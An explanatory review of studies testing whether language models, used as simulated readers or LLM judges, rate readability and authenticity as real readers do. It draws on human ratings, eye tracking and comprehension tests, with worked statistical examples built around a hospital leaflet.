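# Language models as simulated readers: how well their judgements of readability and authenticity match those of real audiences

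## What does it mean for a language model to stand in for a reader?

A simulated reader is a language model instructed to read a text and respond as a certain kind of person would. Researchers use simulated readers to test patient information, science news and fact-checks, and writing software offers them to customers who want a reaction to a text before they send it. The responses are useful to the extent that they match what real people say about the same text, understand from it and do with it. Research on whether they match is fairly new, and much of it dates from 2025 and 2026.

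Suppose a hospital has rewritten its leaflet for patients who go home with a new blood thinner. Before printing it, a staff member asks a language model to answer as a 65-year-old man who left school at sixteen and rate how clear the leaflet is. The model answers "very clear". Real patients might agree, read the leaflet without stumbling, or know afterwards what to do about a missed dose, but any one of these can be true while the others are false.

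The case is close to a real experiment. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models playing patients with 99 people. The models were given persona prompts, which are instructions that assign an identity, such as "you are a 25, male with low education level". A language model produces text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece according to probabilities that depend on all the text before it. That text includes the persona, the leaflet and the question, so changing the persona can shift the odds between "very clear" and "not clear at all", but it does not delete what the model learned in training about blood thinners. Ma and colleagues do not assume that the model takes on anyone's perspective, and test only whether its answers are distributed like those of the matching people.

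### Judges and simulated readers

The hospital could instead have asked the model to rate the leaflet's readability from 0 to 100, without mentioning a patient. A model used this way is called an LLM (large language model) judge. It scores or compares texts without role-playing a reader. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) contains two typical judge prompts. One has the model label a text as elementary, high school or graduate level, and reuses instructions that other researchers had given to human raters. The other has it score the text from 0 to 100, where higher means easier.

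Language models are useful as judges when there is a lot of text to read. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) applied three judge prompts to every abstract from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, between 1987 and 2024, and ran each prompt on six models. Few research projects could afford to pay people to read that much.

Simulated readers turn up where someone wants a reaction from a particular audience, often to one draft after another:

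- In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), a simulated user checked whether summaries suited one of four audiences. With 20 articles, three competing algorithms and three runs of each, that comes to 720 checks.
- *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) describes models with reader profiles that choose between explanations of a fact-check. The choices then serve as training data for a system that rewrites explanations to suit the individual, which saves the expense of collecting preferences from people on a large scale.
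- *KnowledgeGain* (2026) has simulated readers answer questions from background knowledge, read a science article, form a short memory of it and answer again without looking back. Its description of the procedure adds that it is "not intended to replace human evaluation".
- Jiang, Shi and Luo (2025), in *JRE-L*, put a small model in the part of a general reader, whose notes help an editor model and a journalist model revise science news.

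Some writing tools use a language model to stand in for a reader. *Script&Shift* (2025), a research prototype, has a button that returns a paragraph on how an audience named by the writer would receive the draft. Grammarly's commercial tool, *Predict your impact with Reader Reactions*, lets a customer pick an audience or build a profile of a boss, professor or client, and then predicts what that reader will "understand, question, or miss". Grammarly supports this claim only with two customer testimonials.

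People give mostly practical reasons for using models as stand-in readers. Ma and colleagues note that patient feedback is slow to gather and hard to get for every revision of a document, whereas a persona prompt costs a fraction of a human study. This seems right as a practical point, since a hospital that tests a leaflet on people will probably do so once, near the end, while a model can read every draft.

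The same model can be instructed to act as a judge or as a simulated reader, and the role determines what counts as a mistake. A judge can answer every question about blood thinners correctly and still do its job, provided its scores rise and fall with people's. A simulated reader has to make the mistakes people make and answer "I don't know" about as often as they do. If four patients in ten misread the advice about missed doses, a panel of simulated patients who all get it right is a poor stand-in for them.

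### Three ways to measure readability

Readability is how easy a text is for a given reader. Researchers have three main ways of measuring it with human readers, and a model can match the results of one but not another.

The cheapest method is to collect ratings, where people read a text and say how hard it was, or which of two texts was easier. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Formulas, Systems and LLMs are Poor Predictors of Reading Ease*, point out that this is harder than it looks, and that how far raters agree is largely unknown. When the texts differ in subject as well as style, a rating may also reflect the subject.

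An eye tracker measures reading behaviour by recording how long the eyes rest on each word, how many words they skip and how often they jump back. Shorter rests, more skipping and fewer jumps back indicate greater reading ease, meaning that the text takes less effort as people read it. The differences are small. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) reports that simplifying news articles saved native readers of English about 12 milliseconds per word. Over a 300-word leaflet, that is less than four seconds. Eye movements are also noisy and vary a good deal from person to person, so a study needs many readers to detect such a difference.

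Comprehension is how well people can answer questions about the text. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, randomly assigned 4,563 people to original or simplified texts and then asked them multiple-choice questions. Comprehension comes closest to what a hospital cares about, but the score depends on the questions as well as the text. Hard questions make a clear leaflet score badly, and a handful of questions cannot cover everything in it.

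An invented example shows how the three can differ. The hospital has three versions of its leaflet. Version A reads smoothly but tells patients who miss a dose to "carry on as normal", which some take to mean doubling the dose the next day. Version B explains what to do in two rather clumsy sentences. Version C uses the same wording as B under the heading "Your easy guide".

| Version | Rated clarity (1 to 5) | Time per word | Correct answer on missed doses |
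|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 215 ms | 55% |
| B | 3.6 | 240 ms | 85% |
| C | 4.3 | 240 ms | 85% |

People rate leaflet A highest and read it fastest, but nearly half of them come away misunderstanding their medicine. The heading on C raises its ratings without changing reading times or readers' answers. A model that calls A the clearest leaflet matches the ratings and the reading times, but a hospital that relied on that judgement would print the most dangerous version.

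Measures taken from real readers can also diverge. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite several studies of adult native speakers in which reading ease differed substantially but comprehension differed negligibly. The better-designed studies therefore keep the measures separate. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, for instance, scored readers' understanding of diagnosis, treatment, investigations and follow-up, and separately recorded how clear they found the letter and how well they believed they had understood it.

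A readability formula such as the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level computes a score from the length of sentences and the number of syllables in words. The calculation involves no reader, so a model's agreement with a formula is not evidence that the model agrees with people.

### Three senses of authenticity

People also ask models whether a text rings true, and here the vocabulary is less settled. Studies use "authenticity" for at least three things.

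Authenticity can mean faithfulness to the facts, which is how Jiang and colleagues use the word. They showed raters a paper's summary beside the news article made from it and measured authenticity by asking, "How accurate is this article (without factual or common sense errors)?" Raters chose one of five answers, from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". The question did not cover the writer's tone or identity. A separate question covered another part of faithfulness, how well the article conveyed the original paper's information.

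Authenticity can also mean how sincere the author seems. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) defines it as the extent to which readers feel connected to the author and find the author genuine. Miletić and Falk showed researchers pairs of passages and asked which passage better fitted the statements "I felt a sense of connection with the researchers through their writing" and "The authors are genuinely engaged with the topic they studied." A passage could fit both statements well even if it were full of errors.

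The remaining sense is apparent human authorship, or whether readers believe that a person wrote the text. Miletić and Falk did not ask their raters about this, but most of the five participants they interviewed afterwards had been guessing which passage a model had worked on. They relied on cues such as monotonous sentence length, punctuation and bullet lists, and were not very sure of their guesses.

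A text can be sincere, written by a human or accurate without being all three. If a nurse who cares about her patients writes a leaflet by hand and copies the dose wrongly, the leaflet is sincere and human but inaccurate. If a ward manager asks a model to draft an apology, checks every detail and means every word, the letter is sincere and accurate but not written by a human. The family may find it heartfelt at first, then change their minds when they notice the bullet points.

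The senses also differ in what a disagreement between model and people would show. Someone can check a dose against the prescription, so when a model and a reader disagree about accuracy, the model may well be right. Perceived sincerity has no such outside check, so if most readers find a letter cold, a simulated reader that rates it as warm has failed. Authorship is also a matter of fact, but a simulated reader should reproduce what people believe about it, including their wrong guesses.

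One often-repeated worry is that a gap remains between models and people in evaluating the readability and authenticity of text. Jiang and colleagues list this gap among the limitations of their work and suggest narrowing it with human-preference optimisation, which means training a model on pairs of outputs in which people have marked the one they prefer. Their evidence for the gap is fairly thin. On readability, they tried asking a model directly how readable an article was, and they illustrate the disappointing outcome with two passages that the model placed at a similar level although a human reader found one more accessible. On authenticity, they report no comparison between a model's scores and people's. They left that judgement to human raters, partly because an automatic measure of faithfulness had given erratic results in earlier work. Given their questionnaire, "authenticity" is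 also most naturally read as factual accuracy, so we can learn little from their statement about sincerity or authorship. The statement dates from early 2025 and comes from a project built mainly on small open models. The gap is a reasonable hypothesis, but the paper does not quantify it.

### What a correlation shows and hides

Researchers usually measure the gap between a model's judgements and those of human readers with a correlation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), for example, reports how the scores of five LLM judges correlate with human judgements of readability. The most common version, Pearson's r, runs from −1 to 1. If the two sets of scores are plotted against each other, r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and around 0 when the scores have no linear relation.

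Suppose people give five leaflets average clarity ratings of 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 out of 5. A model playing a patient gives the same leaflets 3.0, 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 and 5.0. With x for the people's ratings, y for the model's, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages, the formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The formula for r uses only how far each rating is from the average of its own group, either the people's ratings or the model's. Those distances are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for both groups. The numerator and denominator are therefore both 2.5, and r is 1.

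The correlation is perfect, although the model scores every leaflet 1.5 points too high. This model is ideal for a hospital that wants to know which of its leaflets most needs rewriting. But if the rule is to print anything that scores 3 or more, the model passes all five leaflets, where people would have passed two. The correlation would also be 1 if the model had hardly distinguished between the leaflets, scoring them 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 4.4. Kendall's tau, a related statistic that *Evaluating the Evaluators* also reports, measures only whether pairs of texts come out in the same order, so it misses these problems too. Detecting the inflated scores requires measuring the distance between the model's scores and people's.

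A leaflet with an average rating of 3 may have seemed middling to every reader, or perfectly clear to half of them and hopeless to the rest. A model that always answers 3 matches the average in both cases, but in the second it resembles no actual reader. The correlation between a model's scores and people's also depends on the choice of texts. If the leaflets are mixed with a children's story and a mortgage contract, almost any scorer will correlate well with people, even one that cannot tell one leaflet from another.

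### How close is close enough?

People do not agree perfectly with each other, so it would be unfair to expect a model to agree perfectly with them. The split-half baseline sets a fairer standard. If 20 people have rated the same leaflet, researchers can divide them at random into two groups of ten and compare the groups' average ratings. One group might average 3.2 and the other 3.6, a distance of 0.4. A single division could be a fluke, so researchers repeat it many times (Ma and colleagues did so 200 times) and average the distances. If the result is still about 0.4, a model whose rating is 0.5 from the human average is doing almost as well as another small group of people would, while a distance of 1.5 is too large to be explained by chance differences between readers.

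The same procedure works for correlations. If two halves of a human panel correlate at 0.8 across a set of leaflets, a model that correlates with the human ratings at 0.75 has little room to improve. If the halves correlate at only 0.3, a model at 0.3 also matches them, but the ratings are so noisy that this means very little.

The standard is also easier to meet when the panel is small. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of one point, the mean ratings of two panels of ten will differ by about 0.36 on average by chance, while those of two panels of a thousand will differ by about 0.04. A model with a constant error of 0.3 would pass against the small panel and fail badly against the large one.

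The baseline also cannot show that a panel consists of the wrong people. Ma and colleagues recruited their panel online and asked its members to imagine being patients. The four people who rated articles for Jiang and colleagues all held or were studying for master's degrees, and they stood in for general readers when they read outside their own field. The ratings from two halves of either panel could agree closely and still differ from those of a 65-year-old man who has just left hospital and is reading about his new tablets.

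## Do models rate readability as people do?

Researchers have compared models with people mainly on ratings of difficulty. They usually include readability formulas too, because a model would replace them. For *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Grossman and Chen (2026) searched for peer-reviewed papers from 2025 that measured readability automatically. They found 337 that used formulas and five that prompted a language model.

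Models often beat readability formulas, sometimes by a wide margin. How well they match people is harder to say, because the human scores come from teachers, textbook publishers and online workers, who were not all answering the same question.

### What a formula measures

The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level estimates the US school grade a reader needs in order to understand a text:

Grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

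Suppose the hospital's leaflet contains the sentence "If you miss a dose, take it as soon as you remember." It has 12 words and 14 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × (14 / 12) − 15.59 = 2.86. A child near the end of second grade should be able to read it.

Changing "take it" to "take two" turns the sentence into dangerous advice, but it still has 12 words and 14 syllables, so the grade is still 2.86. Shuffling the words into nonsense doesn't change the grade either.

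The formula also treats long words as hard and short ones as easy, so it misjudges texts when the long words are familiar and the short ones are not. *Evaluating the Evaluators* gives two examples. A children's summary about wind power scores 16.5, the level of a college graduate, probably because of words like "harvesting" and "electricity". A medical abstract about a bile acid in patients with jaundice scores only 10, partly because of abbreviations such as "GCDC" and "SPE".

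Crossley, Heintz and colleagues (2022) add in *A large-scaled corpus for assessing text readability* that the formula is based on 18 passages from Navy training manuals and the reading scores of roughly 600 enlisted sailors. It still has some value, because long sentences and long words do tend to be harder to read and the formula gives the same text the same score every time, but it leaves a lot of room for improvement.

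### GPT-4 and the teachers

For *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4*, Trott and Rivière (2024) had two OpenAI models rate 4,724 English excerpts from 1 (very challenging) to 100 (very easy). The excerpts came from CLEAR, a published collection of short passages with human readability scores. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings correlated with the human scores at r = 0.76, and GPT-4o mini's at r = 0.74. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in human scores that a measure accounts for, so GPT-4 Turbo's ratings accounted for 58%. Crossley and colleagues, who built CLEAR, had found that existing formulas accounted for only 23–34%.

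The human scores came from 1,116 teachers. Crossley and colleagues showed them two excerpts side by side and asked which would be easier "for a student to understand". They collected 111,347 of these choices and converted them into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise choices into a scale. It gives every text a number, such that

P(people choose A as easier than B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

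where a and b are the numbers for texts A and B. If A has a score of 0 and B has −1, teachers should choose A about 73% of the time. The scores in CLEAR run from roughly −3.5 to 1.5.

The teachers were therefore predicting how hard pupils would find the texts, and no pupils took part. Trott and Rivière reproduced this set-up by telling the models to act as "an experienced teacher". Their correlation shows that a model in this role ranks texts much as teachers do. That is useful for choosing classroom reading, but it is indirect evidence of how hard pupils find texts, and weaker evidence still for adults reading a hospital leaflet.

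Trott and Rivière also note that the model's correlation of 0.76 is higher than the correlation of 0.63 between two random halves of the teachers' choices. This doesn't show that the model is better than the teachers, because the researchers compared the model with scores from all the choices, which are less noisy than scores from half of them. A fairer test would correlate the model's ratings with one half at a time. CLEAR's scores had also been public since 2022, so the models may have been trained on them, although the prompt used a different scale.

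The second part of the study tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could change readability as well as rate it. Trott and Rivière preregistered this experiment, publishing their plan before they collected the data. The model rewrote 100 of the excerpts twice, once to make them easier and once harder, at about the same length. People recruited online, who were not selected for experience in education, then rated the readability of the originals and rewrites from 1 to 5. The easier versions averaged 4.48, the originals 3.97 and the harder versions 2.50.

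This is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo can shift people's ratings in the intended direction. The three versions of each excerpt shared a subject, and raters were reminded to focus on the writing rather than the topic's complexity, so the differences in ratings probably come from the writing.

As planned, the analysis excluded ten of the 69 participants because their ratings of the original excerpts correlated with the teachers' scores at r below 0.1. Some of them were probably clicking at random, but the same rule would exclude someone who answered honestly and found different things hard from what teachers expect. No one checked whether the easier versions were faithful to the originals, and a text can be made easier by leaving out the difficult part. The study also reports no correlation between the model's own ratings and those of the remaining 59 people, which would have tested more directly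 whether the model rates texts as people outside education do.

### Science summaries and online readers

The human ratings in *Evaluating the Evaluators* come closer to an ordinary reader's opinion. They come from *Know Your Audience* (2024), in which online workers read summaries of popular scientific papers and rated how easy each one was to read, from 1 to 5. The 60 summaries covered ten papers. For each paper, experts wrote two summaries and GPT-3, an older language model, wrote four.

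Flesch–Kincaid correlated with these ratings at only 0.16. The best of the eight formulas was Dale–Chall, which checks words against a list of familiar ones, at 0.37. Coleman–Liau, which uses the number of letters and sentences per 100 words, was just behind at 0.36, and the worst formula had a slightly negative correlation. Five open models, used as LLM judges, had correlations from 0.45 to 0.56, with Llama 3.3 70B the highest.

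The models' lead is uncertain because the study used only 60 texts. The approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.56 from 60 texts is about 0.36 to 0.71, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the texts summarise only ten papers. The study found a significant difference between Llama 3.3 70B and Flesch-Kincaid, but not between Llama and the two best formulas. Flesch-Kincaid therefore seems a poor guide to these ratings, and the models are probably better than the best formulas too.

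The researchers tried three prompts:

- The simple prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and told the model to assume an adult reader.
- The guidelines prompt added advice on science writing from the American Society for Cell Biology, such as avoiding jargon and using analogies.
- The own-judgement prompt was the simple one plus an instruction to ignore Flesch-Kincaid and other formulas.

The choice of prompt hardly changed the average correlation across the five models, which was 0.52, 0.50 and 0.52. Individual models varied much more. Gemma 7B dropped from 0.55 with the simple prompt to 0.33 with the guidelines, while Mistral 7B rose from 0.46 to 0.54. Llama 3.3 70B did best with the simple prompt, at 0.59. The figure of 0.56 comes from the own-judgement prompt, which the paper uses for its main results.

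The instruction to ignore formulas was there because, with the simple prompt, models occasionally tried to calculate Flesch-Kincaid or another formula instead of judging the text. The researchers suspect this happens because the models' training data so often associate readability with Flesch-Kincaid. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should check for this, because a score calculated from a formula has the formula's faults, and if the model returns only a number, the user can't tell how it was produced.

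### What people have in mind when they rate readability

Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) compared formulas and models on five collections of English texts in *Readability Reconsidered: A Cross-Dataset Analysis of Reference-Free Metrics*. The conference abstract mentions about 1,200 human judgements and five model-based measures, while the preprint has 897 judgements and six such measures. The figures that follow are from the preprint.

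For each collection, the researchers ranked more than 20 measures by how closely they agreed with the human labels, using Kendall's tau. They then averaged each measure's ranks across the five collections, so a lower number is better:

| Measure | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, rating from 1 to 100 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, choosing one of three school levels | 2.4 |
| The same, with five worked examples | 3.2 |
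| Small model trained to score "professionalism" | 4.2 |
| Number of difficult words | 8.6 |
| Flesch grade-level formula | 11.6 |
| Small model trained to score "readability" | 21.0 |

The LLM judges did best, as in the other studies. Surprisingly, the model trained specifically to score readability came last. It scores qualities such as clarity, coherence and sentence structure, and Belem and colleagues suggest that it gave most texts the same score because nearly all of them were clear and grammatical. The "professionalism" model, which estimates how much expertise a text demands, did far better. People's readability ratings seem to depend largely on how much a reader would already need to know.

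The reasons people gave for their ratings support this. In one of the collections, three raters labelled each of 897 explanations by GPT-4 as elementary, high school or graduate level, and wrote down why. Belem and colleagues sorted the reasons given for 90 of these explanations. Raters mentioned vocabulary most often. For the two higher levels, they also frequently mentioned where the topic belongs in the curriculum. One described "a concept that will be brought up in chemistry classes in undergrad". Raters mostly cited examples and analogies when they labelled a text elementary.

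The rater who mentioned chemistry classes was judging the topic as well as the style. Shortening the sentences in that explanation would not change its topic, undergraduate chemistry. Similarly, the British Council found that texts felt easier to teachers assessing them for tests of academic English when the words were familiar or fitted the topic, even if the vocabulary was technically complex. Human and automated ratings agreed best on straightforward texts and diverged on abstract or highly specialised ones.

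Length can affect ratings too. On the GPT-4 explanations, word count alone gave a tau of 0.46, close to the best LLM judge's 0.53. GPT-4 had tended to write longer explanations for more advanced readers, so longer explanations were more likely to be labelled difficult. A model's high correlation on such texts is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears.

### Do better prompts, examples or reasoning help?

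Trott and Rivière's result came from a single collection, and it generalises only partly. Grossman and Chen used a similar prompt with open models on 14 collections in six languages. This method beat the best formula on only six of the collections. CLEAR was one of the six, with a correlation of 0.73 for the model and 0.52 for the formula, but both methods averaged about 0.60 across all 14 collections.

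Part of the problem was the rating scale. In half of the collections, the human raters had used the Common European Framework of Reference, which defines six levels of language proficiency. Giving the model those levels and their definitions, instead of an arbitrary scale from 1 to 9, raised correlations by 0.125 on average. The gain was 0.34 for Russian sentences, but results got slightly worse on two English collections. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each, also worked better than taking only the most likely one. If a model gives a 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 5, the score is 4.4, which separates texts that would otherwise tie at 4. Combining the model's score with a formula raised the average correlation by a further 0.03, so the formulas capture some information that the model's scores do not.

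In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (September 2026), Thieffry and Martinc tested whether reasoning or worked examples would help models judge readability. They used five fairly small open models, three collections of English texts and one of Slovene school textbooks. The models had to name the exact level of each text, such as its school grade. The main measure was Spearman's ρ, a correlation computed on ranks instead of raw scores.

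Reasoning helped only in models trained to reason before answering. Switching it on in two such models raised ρ by 0.14 on average. Asking other models to write out an analysis before giving a level had almost no effect (+0.006), and the same was true of having the model analyse the text in one call and score it in another (−0.004).

Giving models one labelled example text per level raised the average ρ from 0.603 to 0.646, but using two or three per level lowered it slightly, to 0.640 and 0.634. Models that reasoned before answering gained much less from the first example than models that answered directly.

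The best combination was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, with reasoning and one example per level. It beat every formula on the Slovene textbooks (0.75 against 0.44) and on WeeBit, a collection of English texts for different age groups (0.72 against 0.65). But it did worse than average sentence length on Newsela (0.79 against 0.95) and OneStopEnglish (0.51 against 0.60), which both contain articles that editors rewrote for several levels. Editors usually shorten sentences when they simplify an article, so sentence length largely reflects their edits, especially on Newsela.

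Models were much worse at naming a text's exact level than at ranking texts by difficulty. On a sample from Newsela, Gemma 3 27B, without examples or reasoning, ranked the articles well (ρ = 0.81) but hardly ever gave the right grade. Its F1 score, which measures how well the labels themselves match on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.014. The best combination did better, but its F1 score on the five age groups of WeeBit was still only 0.32, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on that collection. The grade a model names is therefore not a reliable way for a hospital to check that its leaflets meet a sixth-grade requirement.

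The results were also somewhat unstable. When Thieffry and Martinc ran their best combination twice on the same 567 texts from OneStopEnglish, with different hardware and context limits, 23% of the labels changed and ρ moved by 0.12. Small differences between models or prompts are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

### Why the correlations differ

The table below compares the main results. The first two rows use Pearson's r and the others Spearman's ρ, so the comparison is rough. The last column includes average sentence length as well as formulas.

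| Texts | Where the human score comes from | Model | Best simple measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR excerpts | Teachers predicting for pupils | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Science summaries | Online workers rating for themselves | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| WeeBit | Intended age group | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Newsela | Editors' intended grade | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| OneStopEnglish | Editors' intended level | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Slovene textbooks | School grade | 0.75 | 0.44 |

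Only the second row uses readers' own ratings of how hard they found the texts. In the bottom four rows, the score is the level a text was meant for, so a model that matches it agrees with editors and curriculum planners. Two of the five collections used by Belem and colleagues also have intended levels as labels. One uses the complexity a science writer aimed for, and the other uses the school grade of a lesson. These labels have some value, because people who write for a given level usually have some idea what its readers can manage. But they can be wrong about real readers in ways that a correlation with the labels would not reveal.

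The correlation between a model's scores and people's ratings also depends on how widely the texts vary in difficulty. If the correlation is 0.80 on a varied set of texts, 64% of the variance in the model's scores follows the ratings and 36% is error. On a set whose ratings are half as spread out, the part that follows the ratings falls to a quarter of its size, from 64 to 16, while the error stays at 36. The correlation drops to √(16 / 52), or about 0.55, although the model is as good as before.

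This could explain much of the gap between the first two rows. CLEAR's texts range from third-grade to twelfth-grade level. The science summaries all describe research papers, and two-thirds of their individual ratings were a 4 or a 5. The difference between 0.76 and 0.56 therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo is a better judge than Llama 3.3 70B.

Topic probably inflates some of the correlations. The CLEAR excerpts differ in subject, genre and age, and teachers rated the literary ones easier on average than the informational ones. Based on the figures Crossley and colleagues report, knowing only whether an excerpt was literary or informational would give a correlation of about 0.29 with the teachers' scores. A language model can easily tell a story from an encyclopedia entry. Using that distinction to rate readability is partly valid, since stories may well be easier to read, but it doesn't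 help a hospital choose between two drafts about the same blood thinner.

For that hospital, the most relevant collections are those that contain the same article at several levels, because the model can't use the topic to guess the level. The model's correlation was only 0.51 on OneStopEnglish but 0.79 on Newsela, and sentence length did better on both. OneStopEnglish has just three levels and Newsela has eleven grades, so range may again explain part of the difference. Trott and Rivière's rewriting experiment is more encouraging, but it tested whether a model could produce an easier version, not whether it could recognise one.

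The models in these studies are old or small by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and none of the studies tested this year's leading models. I expect newer models to order texts at least as well, and perhaps to name levels better. However, comparing a stronger model with teachers' predictions would still not show whether it agrees with pupils' own opinions.

None of this work clearly shows whether models rate readability as general readers do. Most of the models acted as LLM judges, and the only persona, in Trott and Rivière's prompt, was a teacher. The ratings of the science summaries come closest to general readers' opinions, but they are averages over people who wanted different things. *Know Your Audience* found that plain summaries suited readers who knew little about a topic, while readers who knew more did better with complex versions, sometimes even the original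 scientific text.

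## Do readability ratings predict how easily people read?

Language models now usually beat readability formulas at predicting how people rate a text's readability. Grossman and Chen's best prompts outperformed earlier methods on 13 of 14 collections of texts. The models lose this advantage when predicting how easily people read. In an eye-tracking study with 611 readers, the grades six language models gave to texts predicted reading speed less well than either a formula from 1975 or average word length.

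### What an eye tracker records

Gruteke Klein and colleagues measured reading ease by the average time readers' eyes rested on each word (fixation time), the share of words they skipped, and the number of times per word their eyes jumped back to an earlier word (regressions).

All three measures reflect effort. Readers tend to look at a word until they recognise it, which takes longer if the word is rare or unexpected. They can often skip a short word that they predicted. A regression often means that a word didn't fit what came before. Suppose a leaflet says "After you stop the tablets stay in your blood for two days." Many readers will first take "stop the tablets" as a unit. When they reach "stay", the sentence stops making sense, and they look back for the boundary that a comma after "stop" would have marked.

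### A test with 611 readers

Gruteke Klein and colleagues had 360 native speakers of English and 251 people with other first languages read paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles. Each article had two versions, the original and an easier one that staff at a language-teaching website had written for learners. Each participant read 54 paragraphs, half of them in the easier version, and about 100 people read each version of each paragraph.

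Simplification saved the non-native readers 32 milliseconds per word on average, well above the 12 for native speakers. The researchers then tested whether a readability score could predict where the savings were largest. For each paragraph, and separately for each sentence, they calculated two differences:

Change in reading = reading measure for the original − reading measure for the easier version

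Change in score = score of the original − score of the easier version

A method's result is the Pearson correlation between these two differences across 162 paragraphs or 790 sentences. If simplifying one paragraph saves readers 30 milliseconds per word and simplifying another saves 5, a good method's score should change much more for the first than for the second.

The language models acted as LLM judges, without a persona. The main prompt asked for the school grade, from 1 to 12, that suited the text best, and told the model to consider sentence structure, vocabulary and clarity. The study also covered ten formulas and statistical systems and two commercial products. Lexile is common in American schools, and TextEvaluator comes from the Educational Testing Service, a large testing organisation. These are some of the correlations with reading speed, in words per second:

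| Measure | Sentences | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal (explained below) | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Average word length | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Coleman–Liau formula (1975) | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Dale–Chall formula (1948) | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.09 |
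| Flesch–Kincaid formula | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| TextEvaluator | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Lexile | 0.04 | 0.07 |

For single sentences, the best model's grades accounted for about 6% of the variation in how much simplification sped up reading, while surprisal accounted for about 14%. The grades were almost unrelated to skipping or regressions. For single sentences, those correlations were all between -0.09 and 0.09.

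Gruteke Klein and colleagues got similar results with a scale from 1 to 100, so the results are probably not due to the 12-point scale often giving both versions of a sentence the same grade. The results were also similar for native and non-native readers, and for people who had seen a question in advance and were reading to find the answer.

### Why holding the content fixed lowers the scores

The researchers also ran the more usual test, which correlates scores with reading measures across different texts, and most methods did better on it. On paragraphs, correlations with fixation time were weaker when comparing two versions of a text than when comparing different texts, by 0.13 for Flesch–Kincaid, 0.11 to 0.23 for the six language models, and only 0.04 for surprisal.

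The likely reason is differences in topic, which probably inflate correlations with human ratings too. People read an article about monetary policy more slowly than one about a lost dog, so a score that differs only by topic will still correlate with reading time. Two versions of the same article share a topic, so only differences in the writing can affect how quickly people read them.

In the stricter test, the differences between versions are small and noisy. If readers' average times per word vary with a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds, the difference between two groups of 100 readers has a standard error of about 8 milliseconds, which is large compared with an average saving of 12. Even a perfect score would therefore have a correlation well below 1. The noise affects every method, though, and the results for surprisal and word length show a pattern in the data that the models'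 grades largely miss.

The test also doesn't measure whether a model can pick the easier version. A model that always graded the simplified paragraph exactly two grades lower would always identify the easier version, but its change in score would never vary, so it could not predict which paragraphs improved most. The verdict in the paper's title, "poor predictors of reading ease", is fair for the question the researchers asked, but it doesn't show that models are useless for choosing between two drafts.

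The readers also didn't rate the texts, so the study can't show whether people's opinions would have predicted their reading any better than the models' did. Some indirect evidence suggests they might not. CARES, one of the statistical systems, is based on people's judgements of which of two texts they had read more quickly. It reached 0.26 on sentences but only 0.03 on paragraphs. In *Surprisal Takes It All*, an earlier version of the study with only the native speakers, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) concluded from CARES's weak performance that people's impressions of their own reading speed are a poor basis for measuring reading ease. But the problem could equally be the nine text features that CARES uses to reproduce those impressions.

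### Surprisal

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, given the words before it:

Surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. Suppose that, given the leaflet so far, a language model assigns the four words of "Take it with food" probabilities of 1/64, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. Their surprisals are 6, 2, 3 and 1 bits, which average 3. If the writer changes "food" to "nourishment", which has a probability of 1/1024, the last word's surprisal becomes 10 bits and the average rises to 5.25. In the *Guardian* articles, simplification lowered the average from 5.01 bits to 4.77.

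Surprisal is calculated from the probabilities that every language model computes to produce text, so it doesn't require asking the model for a rating. Gruteke Klein and colleagues calculated it with Pythia-70M, a tiny model by current standards, and it still predicted reading ease better than GPT-5's readability ratings did.

There are plausible reasons for this. People also anticipate words as they read and slow down at the ones they didn't expect, so surprisal is close to part of what makes reading slow. Surprisal also depends on every word, so replacing "food" with "nourishment" changes the average, while the grade for the whole paragraph may well stay at 5. The model produces that grade by predicting a number likely to follow the passage and the question, without estimating how long people will look at each word. In its training data, school grades are associated with subjects and curricula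 as much as with style.

This explanation is untested, because the researchers didn't take surprisal and grades from the same model. The correlations hardly changed when they computed surprisal with 31 other models from ten families, the largest with 13 billion parameters, so the advantage isn't specific to Pythia.

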